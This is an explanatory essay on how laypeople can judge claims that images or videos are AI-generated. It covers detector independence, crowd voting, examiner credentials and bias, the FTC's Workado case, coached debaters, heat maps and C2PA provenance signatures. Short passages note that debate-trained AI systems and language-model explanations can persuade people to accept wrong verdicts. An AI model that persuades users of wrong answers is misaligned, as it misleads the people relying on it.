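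That result covers only AI images. The value of two "fake" verdicts also depends on how often two detectors flag the same genuine photo, which we can calculate for the three free detectors from Ali's published counts. At least two of them flagged 33 of the 2,000 genuine photos, compared with about 19 expected from their separate false positive rates if their errors were unrelated. At least two flagged 1,389 of the AI images, which is what unrelated errors would produce. Two or more flags therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 42, instead of the roughly 74 expected if errors were unrelated. With a 2% base rate, this lowers the chance that a flagged image is fake from 60% to 46%.

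The second flag still helped considerably, because a flag from the most accurate of the three detectors alone would give only 23%. Requiring all three to agree eliminated false alarms in this test but caught only 6.5% of the AI images, since one detector hardly flagged anything. Ali compares requiring agreement to Scottish criminal law, under which one witness cannot prove a crucial fact. But the Scottish rule requires the second source to be independent, and two flags don't show that the detectors are. The results also come from one generator and old photographs, and Ali warns that detectors may become less independent as their training data overlaps more.

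At least one of the three detectors flagged 414 of the genuine photos, or about one in five. Someone who wants to discredit a real photo can therefore try one tool after another and post a screenshot of the result that suits them. Readers who see only the screenshot won't know that other tools disagreed.

### News reports and crowds

If ten newspapers report that GetReal found no sign of AI in Netanyahu's café video, a reader still has only one laboratory's finding. The newspapers have confirmed at most that GetReal reported this. A newspaper adds evidence about the video itself when it would probably have dropped the story if GetReal were wrong, for instance because it asks a second laboratory before publishing.

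Members of a crowd, by contrast, may each watch the video and form an opinion. Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026), in *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, paid online workers to judge 96 clips from two research collections. Ten people judged each clip, and 24 of the clips were genuine. Voting removed most of the false alarms, since individual workers wrongly flagged genuine clips 22.5% of the time but the majority did so for only 2 of the 24.

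Majority voting also made missed fakes more common. In one collection, individual workers missed fakes 55% of the time and the majority missed 72%. In the other, the figures were 37% and 44%. The reasons seem to differ. In the first collection, the average worker was wrong about fakes more than half the time, and a majority of such people will usually be wrong even if their mistakes are unrelated. In the second, voting would have reduced misses to about 29% if every worker had had the same 63% chance of spotting each fake and their errors had been unrelated. The majority instead missed 16 of 36, presumably because some fakes fooled almost everyone. The exact figures are uncertain with so few clips, but adding more viewers would not have exposed a fake that most people find convincing.

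Workers who correctly agreed that a clip was fake did not necessarily know what was wrong with it. In the second collection, when only the sound was fake and workers noticed something, they blamed the picture alone in 72% of their answers. Pooling answers worked better in the study by Postiglione and colleagues, where most individual answers were right. A majority opinion is therefore most useful for the kinds of fake that individual viewers usually recognise, and a novice may not know whether the disputed video is one of them.

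### Verdicts reached by different routes

Agreement is usually stronger evidence when the sources could not easily have gone wrong for the same reason. GetReal analysed the picture and sound of the café video, while Reuters compared the room with older photographs. If a customer also said that she saw Netanyahu order his coffee, she might be lying or mistaken, but for different reasons. Compression or a new AI generator might mislead every laboratory that looks for traces in the pixels, but neither would affect her memory.

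Suppose that each of the three verdicts is five times as likely if the video is genuine as if it is fake, and that their errors are unrelated. A reader who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the video was fake should lower that estimate to about 0.2%. If the three laboratories had all repeated the same pixel analysis, the reader should lower it only to about 5%.

The calculation works only if each route could have exposed the particular fake. The matching furniture is strong evidence against a scene that AI invented from scratch, but it is no evidence against a forger having pasted Netanyahu's face onto real footage of the café. The customer could expose the pasted face, so her account would be very useful alongside the other two verdicts.

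Sources that use different methods may also influence each other. The customer may have watched the video before she described the visit. An examiner who already knows that a news agency has confirmed the location may be quicker to attribute odd pixels to a phone's portrait mode. Three teams that work separately but examine the same badly compressed copy are all exposed to its faults.

### What a novice can find out about independence

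A reader can often trace a claim to its origin by following links and looking for the same quotation in several articles. A juror can learn from cross-examination whether the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion, and whether both had the same copy of the file. An editor can ask a company who made the detector it runs. All of them can also reasonably ask how many experts or tools somebody consulted and what each one found.

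A novice can get some evidence of whether two sources make the same mistakes by counting how often they disagree, without knowing which was right. In the example above, detectors with unrelated errors would disagree on about 10 of every 100 files. The pair that shares most of its false alarms would disagree on about 4, and a detector and its copy would never disagree. Very accurate sources would also seldom disagree, so a low count alone is weak evidence of shared errors. But if two sources are known to make mistakes and never disagree over hundreds of files, they are probably making the same mistakes.

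Other questions require expertise, such as whether two detectors respond to the same trace or whether a shared training collection matters for this file. Levy's doubt applies to these questions. A novice can ask someone they already trust, but a developer's assurance that its product is "independent" is not enough.

Finding a connection between sources is generally easier than ruling one out, because one shared laboratory is enough to establish a connection, while there is always another possible link to check. Novices should therefore count the separate origins they can identify instead of the number of sources. When sources whose relationship is unknown agree, they deserve some extra weight, but much less than multiplying their likelihood ratios would give.

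## Credentials, accreditation and conflicts of interest

Degrees, certificates and jobs are also a form of agreement among experts, because experts award them. A juror may never learn an examiner's error rate, but will usually hear her qualifications early in her testimony and may also hear who is paying her. Both are attractive cues because they are easy to find out.

### Credentials as condensed agreement

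Goldman treats a credential as a special case of agreement among experts. He assumes that established authorities certify a trainee once she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and knows, or at least believes, what they consider the basic facts of the field. A certificate in video analysis therefore summarises a judgement that a juror could not have made, but that judgement is only as reliable as the people who made it. If instructors teach that AI-made people have malformed hands, their graduates will all check hands and be misled once generators draw hands well, so five examiners with the same certificate may be less independent than they seem.

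A whole profession can overrate itself in this way. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but that their expertise was scientifically doubtful. Members of a field may also habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves, because doing so helps them win funding. Outsiders struggle to notice this, since everyone who could tell them belongs to the field or competes with it.

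Thomas Grundmann, in *Experts: What Are They and How Can Laypeople Identify Them?*, points out that certificates and awards mainly reflect past expertise. Peter Duesberg was a famous virologist before he began to deny that a virus causes AIDS. Media examiners can also fall behind as technology changes. Someone who qualified in 2019 did so before most of today's video generators existed. Grundmann also distinguishes having expertise from using it to make a particular judgement. A well-qualified examiner may reach a verdict because of bias or haste, and a non-expert can't tell this from her qualifications.

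### Anderson's three tests

Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, argues that anyone with a high school education and access to the web can judge whom to trust on a scientific question. She proposes three tests:

- **Expertise.** Is the person in a position to know? Anderson ranks people on eight levels: laypeople; science graduates and people with a distant professional degree; PhD scientists from other fields; outside scientists with a relevant skill, such as a statistician judging the use of statistics; scientists trained in the field; active researchers in it; researchers whose findings others build on; and the field's leaders. The weight their testimony deserves rises most steeply over the last three levels.
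- **Honesty.** Conflicts of interest count against a person, as do past fraud, misleading statistics or quotations, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents.
- **Epistemic responsibility.** Does the person answer to others who know the subject? Bad signs include withholding data or methods, going to the press before making the case to experts, repeating a refuted claim without replying to the refutation, and promoting theories that the public knows to be baseless.

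One objection to trusting credentials is that highly qualified people sometimes mislead the public. *Misplaced trust in expertise* distinguishes fake experts, who lack competence, from epistemic trespassers, who are competent in a different field, and "rogue experts", who have the right competence but systematically give unreliable advice. Rogue experts may be the most dangerous for novices, because their credentials are real and relevant. The paper's examples of apparent experts who spread false claims about Covid-19 vaccines include Luc Montagnier, who shared the 2008 Nobel Prize in medicine. A novice who used only Anderson's ranking might have put him near the top.

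Anderson would tell that novice to apply the other two tests, then look for a consensus of trustworthy experts and accept it despite a handful of dissenters. This is good advice about vaccines or the climate, but there is rarely a consensus about a single video, which perhaps three people have examined. Anderson recommends suspending judgement until a consensus forms, but a juror cannot wait. Her ranking also favours research over casework, so a police examiner who authenticates recordings every week but publishes nothing could rank below a professor who has never worked on a disputed file.

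### What examiners' credentials cover

Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, to assess whether a laboratory has competent staff, suitable equipment, documented and validated methods, and procedures for monitoring its results, which may include proficiency tests. Accreditation covers only the activities listed in its scope, so a laboratory accredited for recovering data from phones may not be accredited for authenticating video. Even when authentication is in scope, the standard sets no maximum error rate and does not prescribe the test files. Two laboratories could both be accredited even if one validated its method on output from last month's AI generators and the other on spliced photographs from 2018. A juror would therefore learn more from the scope and the validation study than from the fact that a laboratory is accredited.

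LEVA, an association for forensic video analysts, and the International Association for Identification certify individual video examiners on the basis of training, experience and assessment. A juror cannot tell from a certificate how many fakes an examiner missed or how many genuine files she rejected, and the exam cannot have covered generators that appeared after she took it. General training may not carry over to AI media either, since more experience in digital forensics did not help the intelligence analysts whom Kamali and colleagues tested.

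The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE) is a US body that writes guidance for examiners. Its *Proficiency Test Guidelines* (2015) list six areas for testing examiners: photography, computer forensics, mobile devices, audio, video analysis and image analysis. AI-made pictures are not a separate area, though a laboratory could include them in an image test. The guidelines are still on SWGDE's list of current documents, which has entries as recent as July 2026. No title on that list concerns detecting AI-made media. The closest is a 2021 overview of AI trends in video analysis.

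SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) includes AI-made images in its definitions. Examiners who follow it work on a copy, inspect both the file's structure and the visible scene, and record their steps as they work. A comparably trained person then reviews the result independently. Examiners should not give a numerical probability without research to support it. These practices protect against carelessness, and a juror has reason to doubt an examiner who ignores them.

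The same guide gives no error rates, so an examiner who followed it can show that she worked carefully, but not how often careful examiners are right. SWGDE warns that a forger can alter a single image in ways that a trained examiner may not detect, and so recommends examining a series of images or a video. To recognise computer-generated pictures, it advises examiners to look at the people in them and at details such as hair, skin creases and the number of fingers. This advice will help less as generators improve, and it does not help with pictures that contain no people.

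Other guides leave the same gap. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Image Authentication*, a draft from a US forensic standards programme, explicitly offers no criteria for assessing an examiner's competence and does not describe the limitations of particular techniques. The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published its manual on authenticating digital images in 2021, before text-to-image generators came into wide use. Such guides describe how examiners should work, but someone else still has to measure how good the results are. Ronin4n6 Labs' *New White Paper* (2026), from a small forensic laboratory, concludes that current approaches to detecting AI-made video do not yet meet the standards required for forensic use, and if that is right, an examiner's certificate cannot make up for the weakness of the methods.

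### Interests and hired experts

Goldman thinks that a novice who has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no such evidence about the rival, and no other basis for choosing between them should trust the rival more. Novices can also discover experts' interests relatively easily. His main example is a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports with nonprofit funding, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The figures do not show which group was more accurate, since companies may mostly pay for studies of their most promising drugs.

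An experiment can remove this ambiguity by randomly assigning which side pays each expert. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The researchers trained them to use two tools for assessing sex offenders. Weeks later, the experts returned for what they believed was paid consulting and met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told half that he worked for the prosecution and half that he worked for the defence. All the experts then scored the same offenders' files.

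Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores about three points higher on average on a psychopathy checklist than those who thought they were working for the defence. The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if the two had met in court. In 29% of these pairs, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher, a gap that ordinary scoring error would produce less than 3% of the time. Six points can matter a good deal on this scale, which ends at 40 and has a usual danger threshold of 30. The effect was smaller on a second tool that leaves less to the expert's judgement.

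Qualifications would not have helped a juror identify the biased experts, because bias was unrelated to experience or specialty. Asking the experts would not have helped either. When the researchers later sent them their scores, those in public jobs thought private practitioners were more vulnerable to bias, and older and younger experts blamed each other. Not every expert was biased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*. But the lawyer's influence was brief, and in real cases lawyers can also choose experts who already lean their way.

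Scoring offenders differs from authenticating a video, so the effect may not be the same size. Allegiance can hardly change whether two hashes match, but it could change whether an examiner attributes odd pixels to a phone's portrait mode or to a forger, and SWGDE calls the examination of scene content subjective. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarises a 2014 study in which experts also seemed to report and interpret scores from a structured tool differently depending on which side had hired them. Two examiners could similarly agree on a detector's score but describe it to a jury very differently.

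A laboratory can reduce the problem by withholding facts that examiners do not need. SWGDE suggests that a case manager reword the request before an examiner sees it. A juror can ask whether the examiner knew which answer each side wanted before she formed her opinion. An examiner hired directly by one side will nearly always have known.

Bias weakens the verdicts that serve an expert's interest more than those that go against it. Suppose an impartial examiner has the same error rates as the detector in the earlier example, calling 90% of fakes and 5% of genuine files fake. A client who wants the file to be fake then leads her to change one in five of her "genuine" verdicts to "fake", whether or not they were correct. She now calls 92% of fakes and 24% of genuine files fake, and the likelihood ratio of her "fake" verdict drops from 18 to 3.8. If the file was equally likely to be fake or genuine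 beforehand, her "fake" verdict now makes it 79% likely to be fake, down from 95%. Her "genuine" verdict is as informative as before, because the bias removes one in five of both the correct and the incorrect ones. A verdict that goes against the expert's interest should therefore get the same weight as one from an impartial expert.

### Workado's accuracy claim

Companies that sell detectors have an interest in advertising high accuracy. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, announced a case against one of them, Workado, over its detector of AI-written text. The charges did not concern the image detector that Workado also sold.

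According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3% accurate and charged $49 a month for unlimited use. Students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, using research abstracts by people and by ChatGPT, and had published their test results online. Workado took the 98.3% figure from their results on academic text and ran no tests on the marketing copy that its customers mostly submitted. On non-academic text, the students' best overall accuracy was 74.5%, and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written samples.

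The FTC's announcement presented 53% as the accuracy rate and quoted an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". This fairly describes how well it caught AI text, but 53.2% is the share of AI texts it detected, not the share of all its answers that were right. If half of the samples were AI-written and both figures came from the same test, the model wrongly flagged only about 4% of human texts. A flag would then be useful evidence, since it would be about 13 times as likely for an AI text as for a human one, while a pass would lower a 50% chance of AI authorship only to 33%.

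Customers could have seen the problem with the advertised figure without understanding language models, because anyone can tell that a research abstract is unlike an advertisement. But they would first have had to find out which model Workado was using and look up how its makers had tested it.

### When the seller knows most

Novices should not ignore everyone with something to sell. Tech Policy Press' *Synthetic Media Policy* cites one expert's estimate that roughly half a dozen companies and research firms do advanced media forensics in the United States. Rejecting every source with a financial stake would mean rejecting much of the available knowledge. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) evaluate signed provenance, watermarks and fingerprinting. They all work for Microsoft, which makes AI products and has promoted provenance standards. They have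 a stake in which methods other people adopt, but they also probably know more than most outsiders about how those methods fail.

*Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) gives some idea of how much an interest can distort test results. It compared studies of three tools for predicting reoffending, some by the tools' creators and some by independent researchers. The correlation between the tools' predictions and actual reoffending was 0.37 in the creators' studies and 0.28 in the independent ones, where 0 would mean that the tools were useless. The independent studies still found that the tools worked. Buyers can't apply the same discount to detectors, because Workado's figure was much further from the truth. A cautious buyer can treat a seller's figure as the best the product is likely to do, and look for a test by someone who does not profit from the result.

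GetReal's verdict on Netanyahu's café video shows why it matters which conclusion a conflict of interest favors. GetReal sells protection against deepfakes, so it may gain when people think deepfakes are everywhere. That interest cannot explain why it reported no sign of AI in the video. The company could still have been wrong, but a critic would need a different reason for saying so.

The same reasoning applies to Martin, whose online host says that fact-checkers take money from technology companies. If this is true, it gives Martin a reason to look for a verdict from someone without that funding, such as the café's owner or a rival newsroom, but it is not evidence that the video is fake. Martin should also ask what his host earns from an audience that likes being told that inconvenient videos are fake.

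### What penalties for being wrong add

An accuracy claim is informative only if sellers of good detectors make it more often than sellers of bad ones. If 90% of both groups advertise "98% accurate", a buyer learns nothing. If fear of punishment cuts the share among sellers of bad detectors to 30%, sellers of good detectors are three times as likely to make the claim, and a buyer who started at even odds can be 75% confident that a detector advertised this way is good. Penalties can therefore give novices evidence about a product they cannot test.

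The FTC's order against Workado allows the company to advertise a detector's effectiveness only if it has reliable evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado must also post a description of that evidence within a day of making a claim. The order covers detectors of text, images and video, and each violation could cost the company up to $53,088. Workado, which neither admitted nor denied the allegations, also had to write to its customers. CyberScoop quotes the draft letter: "The FTC says we didn't have proof to back up those claims."

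These terms make Workado's future claims more credible than its old ones, but they do less for its competitors' claims because the order binds only Workado. None of the provisions in the FTC's analysis makes the company pay for what it had already advertised, so a competitor might conclude that a first false claim carries little financial risk. The order also penalizes claims made without evidence rather than wrong verdicts, so a seller with sound tests would face no penalty under such an order when its detector mislabels somebody's photograph.

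Penalties for wrong verdicts work only when someone discovers the mistake. They also do little about sincere incompetence, since people who believe they are right do not expect to be penalized. And they can make experts evasive if a wrong verdict damages their reputation but an "inconclusive" one does not.

Who imposes the penalty also matters. Goldman describes an expert who regularly testifies for the defence and whose future work depends on how strong her testimony is today. She is accountable to the lawyers who hire her, and they may punish her for an honest concession. Anderson's test of responsibility is better here because it depends on whether someone answers to people who can recognise a mistake. An examiner who gives the other side her notes, and whose laboratory would reopen old cases if she proved unreliable, has a reason to be right as well as persuasive.

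## Explanations and debates between experts

An examiner who has to persuade people who can recognise a mistake must give them her reasons. Jurors and readers often hear those reasons too, sometimes in a debate with an examiner who disagrees. Goldman's list of evidence for choosing between experts starts with their arguments, but he thinks novices can seldom judge directly which argument is better.

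### Judging the argument or the arguer

In what Goldman calls direct argumentative justification, a listener has good reason to accept an argument's premises and can see that they strongly support its conclusion. Suppose an examiner argues that a video cannot date from 2019 because a shop in the background opened in 2022. A reader can look up when the shop opened and needs no training to see that the conclusion follows. The reader then no longer has to rely on the examiner's skill, even though she supplied the argument.

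Most arguments about authenticity are harder to follow than this one. The juror in the burglary case cannot assess either examiner's argument, but he can see how each responds to the other. Suppose the prosecution's examiner offers a rebuttal to everything the defence's examiner presents, and the defence's examiner never rebuts her evidence. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority. The juror cannot tell whether her rebuttals are correct, but he may infer that she probably knows more or has better methods, and that her conclusion is therefore more likely to be true. He then has indirect argumentative justification for believing it. Goldman considers quick and fluent answers a much weaker sign of expertise than objections the other expert leaves unanswered, because a well-coached witness can sound better informed than she is.

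### How coaching weakens the cue

In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero considers coaching a more serious problem than this. He is concerned with experts whose interests may differ from their listeners'. Novices cannot assess the content of a reply, so a coach can train an expert to answer every objection confidently, even when she has no real answer. The juror would count her empty replies as rebuttals, so coaching can give her apparent dialectical superiority as well as fluency.

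Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts "every single time" unless the experts are skilled debaters too. In his view, a smooth rebuttal shows that someone knows the issues and argues well, but the same may be true of an industry's paid advocate. AI systems trained to win debates raise the same worry.

Suppose that without coaching, jurors think the examiner who is right won 80% of the time. A win then has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80/20). If coaching makes both examiners equally likely to win, the ratio falls to 1 and the jurors learn nothing from the result. If only the examiner who is wrong hires a coach and then wins 70% of the time, jurors who side with the winner will be wrong 70% of the time.

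Levy's phrase "every single time" is probably too strong for viral videos, since examiners may have only a few hours to prepare. Levy also accepts that a debate can expose someone who barely knows the subject, so debates are more useful for ruling out a commentator who never opened the file than for choosing between two well-prepared professionals.

### What is harder to rehearse

Novices can pay less attention to who seems to be winning and more to whether an expert makes claims that could be shown to be false. A coach can teach anyone to make a specific claim, such as that a clock in the video shows ten past four, but cannot make it true, and anyone who looks at the clock can see if it is false. The claim must also bear on the verdict, because an expert who reads the clock correctly may still misjudge the pixels.

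An expert also takes a risk by stating in advance what would show that she is wrong. For example, an examiner might concede that her verdict fails if the phone's original file lacks a certain trace, so the other side knows where to look. Somebody has to be able to test the condition before the novice must decide. The examiner would risk very little by promising to change her mind if the forger confesses.

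Failure to answer a direct question is harder to interpret, because an honest expert with no coaching may hesitate over a clever objection, and "I don't know" is sometimes the right answer. The most revealing questions are those that any honest examiner could answer without rehearsal, since there are few innocent reasons to evade them. They include which copy of the file she examined, which tools she ran, and whether any of them contradicted her verdict.

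### Two explanations of one verdict

Imagine a clip of people running across a sunny London square, with a caption that dates it to noon on 15 December. Two examiners conclude that the caption is false.

One expert points out that the shadows are about as long as the people are tall, which on level ground happens when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. At noon in London in mid-December, the sun is only about 15 degrees up, so a person's shadow should be more than three and a half times their height. Shadows are shortest around noon, so no other hour of that day fits either. A reader can confirm the sun's height with a free sun-position calculator and check weather records to see whether the sun shone in London that day.

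The other examiner reports that the clip's frequency spectrum contains regular peaks of the kind AI video generators leave. She may be right, and her finding may be better evidence that AI made the clip. But a reader cannot find the peaks or tell how often ordinary compression produces similar ones, and so must go back to asking about her record, her interests and whether others agree.

The shadows show only that something is wrong with the caption or the scene. Genuine footage from a sunny day in April could have the same shadows, so a reader who has checked them still has no reason to think AI was involved.

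Many explanations fall between these two. If an examiner says that a man's fingers blur together, readers can see the blur but may not know how often it occurs in genuine footage, and so can't judge how well it supports the examiner's conclusion. Viewers who were suspicious of Netanyahu's café video were in this position, as are people who read a detector's list of suspicious artefacts.

### Heat maps

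Some image detectors come with a heat map, which colours the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the score most. Researchers can test a map by blurring the highlighted area. If the detector relied on that area, its score should change more than when they blur a random area.

Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, ran this test on photos like those shoppers attach to product reviews, comparing 15 ways of drawing the map. With an early version of their detector, which labelled 96 of 100 partly edited photos as real, no method did better than a random map. With an improved version, 12 methods did better on edited photos and 8 on fully AI-generated ones. The three that failed on edited photos were all variants of Grad-CAM, a widely used technique.

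A map can also highlight the right object by accident. Kuturin and colleagues drew a blob in the centre of every photo without using the detector, and the blobs matched the edited areas about as well as their best method did. Viewers who see a suspicious object highlighted in red therefore cannot assume that the detector reacted to that object.

Biswas got better results from Grad-CAM, but only when the detector was good at recognising a generator's fakes. Across 20 generators, the correlation between the detector's skill and the accuracy of its heat maps was 0.94. When the detector could not recognise the fakes, the highlighted areas had no measurable connection with its score. Heat maps are thus least reliable when the detector fails, which is when viewers most need a warning, and viewers cannot tell a meaningless map from an accurate one by looking.

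Even an accurate heat map shows only where a detector found its evidence, and that evidence may be poor. *The impact of neural network visualizations on user decision making*, a master's thesis from Brno University of Technology, compared three groups judging possible deepfake faces. One group had no help, another saw an AI score, and the third saw the score and a heat map. Unaided people scored 67% on a measure that reflects both missed fakes and false alarms, and AI help did not significantly improve results overall.

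### Better judgement or more agreement

An explanation can improve people's accuracy without helping them notice a detector's mistakes. Suppose a detector is right 80% of the time, and viewers accept 70% of its correct verdicts and 70% of its wrong ones. The viewers are right 62% of the time. If a persuasive explanation leads them to accept 90% of both kinds, their accuracy rises to 74%, but they also accept 90% of the detector's mistakes instead of 70%. A useful explanation would make people more likely to accept correct verdicts than wrong ones, so experiments need to report the acceptance rate for each separately.

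*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) describes an experiment in which people judged whether texts were deceptive with help from a program that was much more accurate than they were. People followed the program more often when they saw highlights on the words that influenced its predictions, but random highlights also had this effect. They still followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones.

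Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested explanations written by a language model. They asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a student passed a course. Everyone saw the model's prediction, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

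The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. Marusich and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. The extremely persuasive explanations did not increase agreement further, perhaps because people found them unconvincing. Neither task involved images or recordings, but people judging a deepfake could have the same difficulty, since a language model can write a plausible reason for a wrong answer.

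*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared people's answers after they saw an AI prediction with their answers after they also saw an explanation of it. When the prediction was wrong, 34% of answers were correct both before and after people saw the explanation. When the prediction was right, the share fell from 65% to 62%. The analysis covered only 27 people, so it could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

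People are also poor judges of which explanations help them. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, asked 36 students with a computer science background to predict how detectors would classify texts. The students then studied explanations of other decisions by the same detector and tried again. Accuracy fell from 74% to 64% among those who saw explanations from LIME, a method that picks out the ten most influential words. The other two methods tested produced small gains that could have been due to chance. Yet students rated LIME the most useful of the three. The task was to predict the detector, so the results do not show how well the students could recognise AI-written text themselves.

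User satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation works. *LayLens* (2025) reports that 12 of 15 users felt more confident about detecting deepfakes after trying a tool that explains them in plain language. Each user examined ten images, all manipulated, so the study could not show whether the tool helped anyone tell fakes from genuine pictures. In *XPlainVerse* (2026), people preferred detailed machine-written explanations of deepfakes to human ones in 62% of comparisons and the human ones in 30%. They also tended to think the machine-written ones contained fewer unsupported claims. But in another part of the evaluation, people recognised only 46% of the fakes, which suggests that many raters could not have judged those claims well.

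### Explained detection of AI-written text

In *Show, Don't TELL*, Creo and Ranganath (2026) present TELL, a detector that marks passages in a text, explains in words why each one suggests a human or an AI author, and then gives a verdict. They want a professor who suspects a student of cheating to have more information than "95% AI".

The AI-text detector TELL was fairly accurate in a test on 5,000 texts, half of them AI-written, with an AUC of 92.7%. When set to flag only 1% of human texts, it caught 63.8% of the AI-written ones. Five language models also compared its comments with 1,000 comments by human experts on 200 texts. They preferred TELL's comments 72.3% of the time, on criteria such as concreteness and plausibility.

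That preference is weak evidence that the comments help readers. Creo and Ranganath had trained TELL partly by rewarding comments that another language model rated as credible, so the judges may have favoured a style that such models rate highly. TELL's comments were also about a quarter longer on average. Neither result shows whether the stated reasons led to the verdict.

Creo and Ranganath hope that the comments will build trust, help users catch wrong verdicts and teach them to recognise AI writing. They did not test the comments on people, citing a limited budget, and they acknowledge that explanations can make users cling to a wrong verdict.

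Their best example is an AI-written passage about a file-sharing system that describes two servers, then makes one of them the client. A professor can confirm the contradiction without trusting TELL, but students write contradictory sentences too, and she does not know how much more often AI does. TELL's comment is still more useful than a percentage because she can ask the student what the sentence means.

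Giving people the underlying evidence may help more than giving them a better-written explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 online workers checked facts with an AI system and could open the documents it had used. They overwhelmingly rated those documents the most useful source, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. Those who said they relied less on the AI were also more likely to use the documents. These are self-reports, which the LIME result gives some reason to doubt. But even if the ratings are unreliable, documents have the advantage that a reader who distrusts an examiner can still look at the weather record she cites.

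## Signed records of where a file came from

A provenance credential, the signed record of a file's source and edits, also gives novices something they can check without forensic training. The device or program that makes a file signs a record of it at the start, and viewers can later check whether the file and the record still match. Examiners and detectors instead look for traces of forgery after the fact. The main open standard for credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that Microsoft co-founded in 2021. C2PA's public name for them is Content Credentials.

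### How the check works

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of a flood with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera calculates the picture's hash, a short code that any alteration would change.
2. It puts the hash into a record, along with statements about the picture such as the time and the camera model.
3. It signs the record with a private key, which is a secret number stored in the camera. Only someone with this key could produce the signature, but anyone can check it with a matching public key.
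4. It attaches a certificate that links the public key to a named company or product. The certificate comes from a certificate authority, an organisation that verifies who controls a key.
5. A reader opens the picture in software that supports the standard, or uploads it to a checking website. The software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and uses the public key to check the signature.
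6. The software also checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on a trust list, which is a published list of the authorities that C2PA has accepted.

Web browsers identify websites with the same kind of certificate, as C2PA (2025) points out, so the method has decades of use behind it.

A forger who alters the picture changes its hash, so the picture no longer matches the record. If they also change the hash in the record, the signature is no longer valid. They can sign the new record with their own key, but then the certificate will either carry a different name or won't trace back to an authority on the list. The chance that an altered picture matches by accident is about 1 in 10^77 with the hash function that C2PA gives as an example.

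When the newspaper's picture editor crops the photo, her software signs a new record that includes the camera's record. Readers usually cannot recheck the camera's hash, because the uncropped picture is not included with the cropped one. The software checks the original when the editor imports it, and records the result. Readers therefore rely on the software to have done this check properly.

### What a successful check establishes

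If every step succeeds, the picture has not changed since someone who controlled the private key signed it, and a listed authority has linked that key to the name on the certificate. Someone could still have staged the scene, or the caption could be wrong about where the flood happened. Statements in the record may also be false, for example if someone with a valid certificate signs an old file and gives it an invented history.

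C2PA acknowledges that provenance information alone cannot establish whether content is true. But it also describes a badge that labels a file "authentic and intact", and it defines authenticity more narrowly than people ordinarily do, as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering. A reader who takes "authentic" in the everyday sense will conclude too much from the badge.

A credential is useful only if it addresses the doubt people have. A signature from Netanyahu's office on the café video would have added little, because doubters already accepted that his office had posted the video and suspected the office of faking it. A credential from the phone that filmed the visit would have been better evidence against a wholly AI-made scene, but someone could still have used the phone to film a screen, as the forger did in Scientific American's murder story.

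### Whom the novice still has to trust

A novice can run this check, much as anyone with a computer can rerun a machine-checked mathematical proof. In Goldman's terms, the check makes one esoteric statement exoteric, namely that the file is unchanged since signing. But the result is only as good as several people whom the novice has probably never met:

- The device maker has to build a camera that signs only what it records and keeps its key secret.
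- The key holder has to make true statements and keep the key from anyone who would misuse it.
- The people who run the trust list have to admit only careful authorities and remove those that fail.
- The developers of the checking tool have to make it perform every step and display the result accurately.

The novice now has to judge whether people are honest and their systems are secure, instead of judging forensic arguments about compression or sensor noise.

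Novices are often better placed to judge honesty. A reader who has followed a news agency for years has some idea whether it would sign a fake, and a credential lets her apply that judgment to a copy posted by a stranger. Microsoft's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes a list of verified news publishers, run by the International Press Telecommunications Council, that helps software confirm that a signature belongs to the publisher it names. This is a clear case of what Levy calls extending trust. Martin, who thinks the agency lies, learns from its signature only that the agency is responsible for the picture. He might give more weight to a signature from the phone that took it, since he probably doesn't distrust the phone's maker.

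Security is harder to judge, because few readers know how well a camera protects its key. C2PA now runs a conformance programme that assesses products and certificate authorities, and certificates can record how secure a product is. Novices can use this information much as they use a laboratory's accreditation. At present they may never see it, because there is no guidance yet on how to show security levels to the public, as Young and colleagues note in their study for Microsoft.

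### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

In August 2025, Nikon released an update that let photographers sign pictures with its Z6 III camera. It aimed the service mainly at media organisations and creators who need their pictures to be highly trustworthy. Nikon confirmed a fault eight days later.

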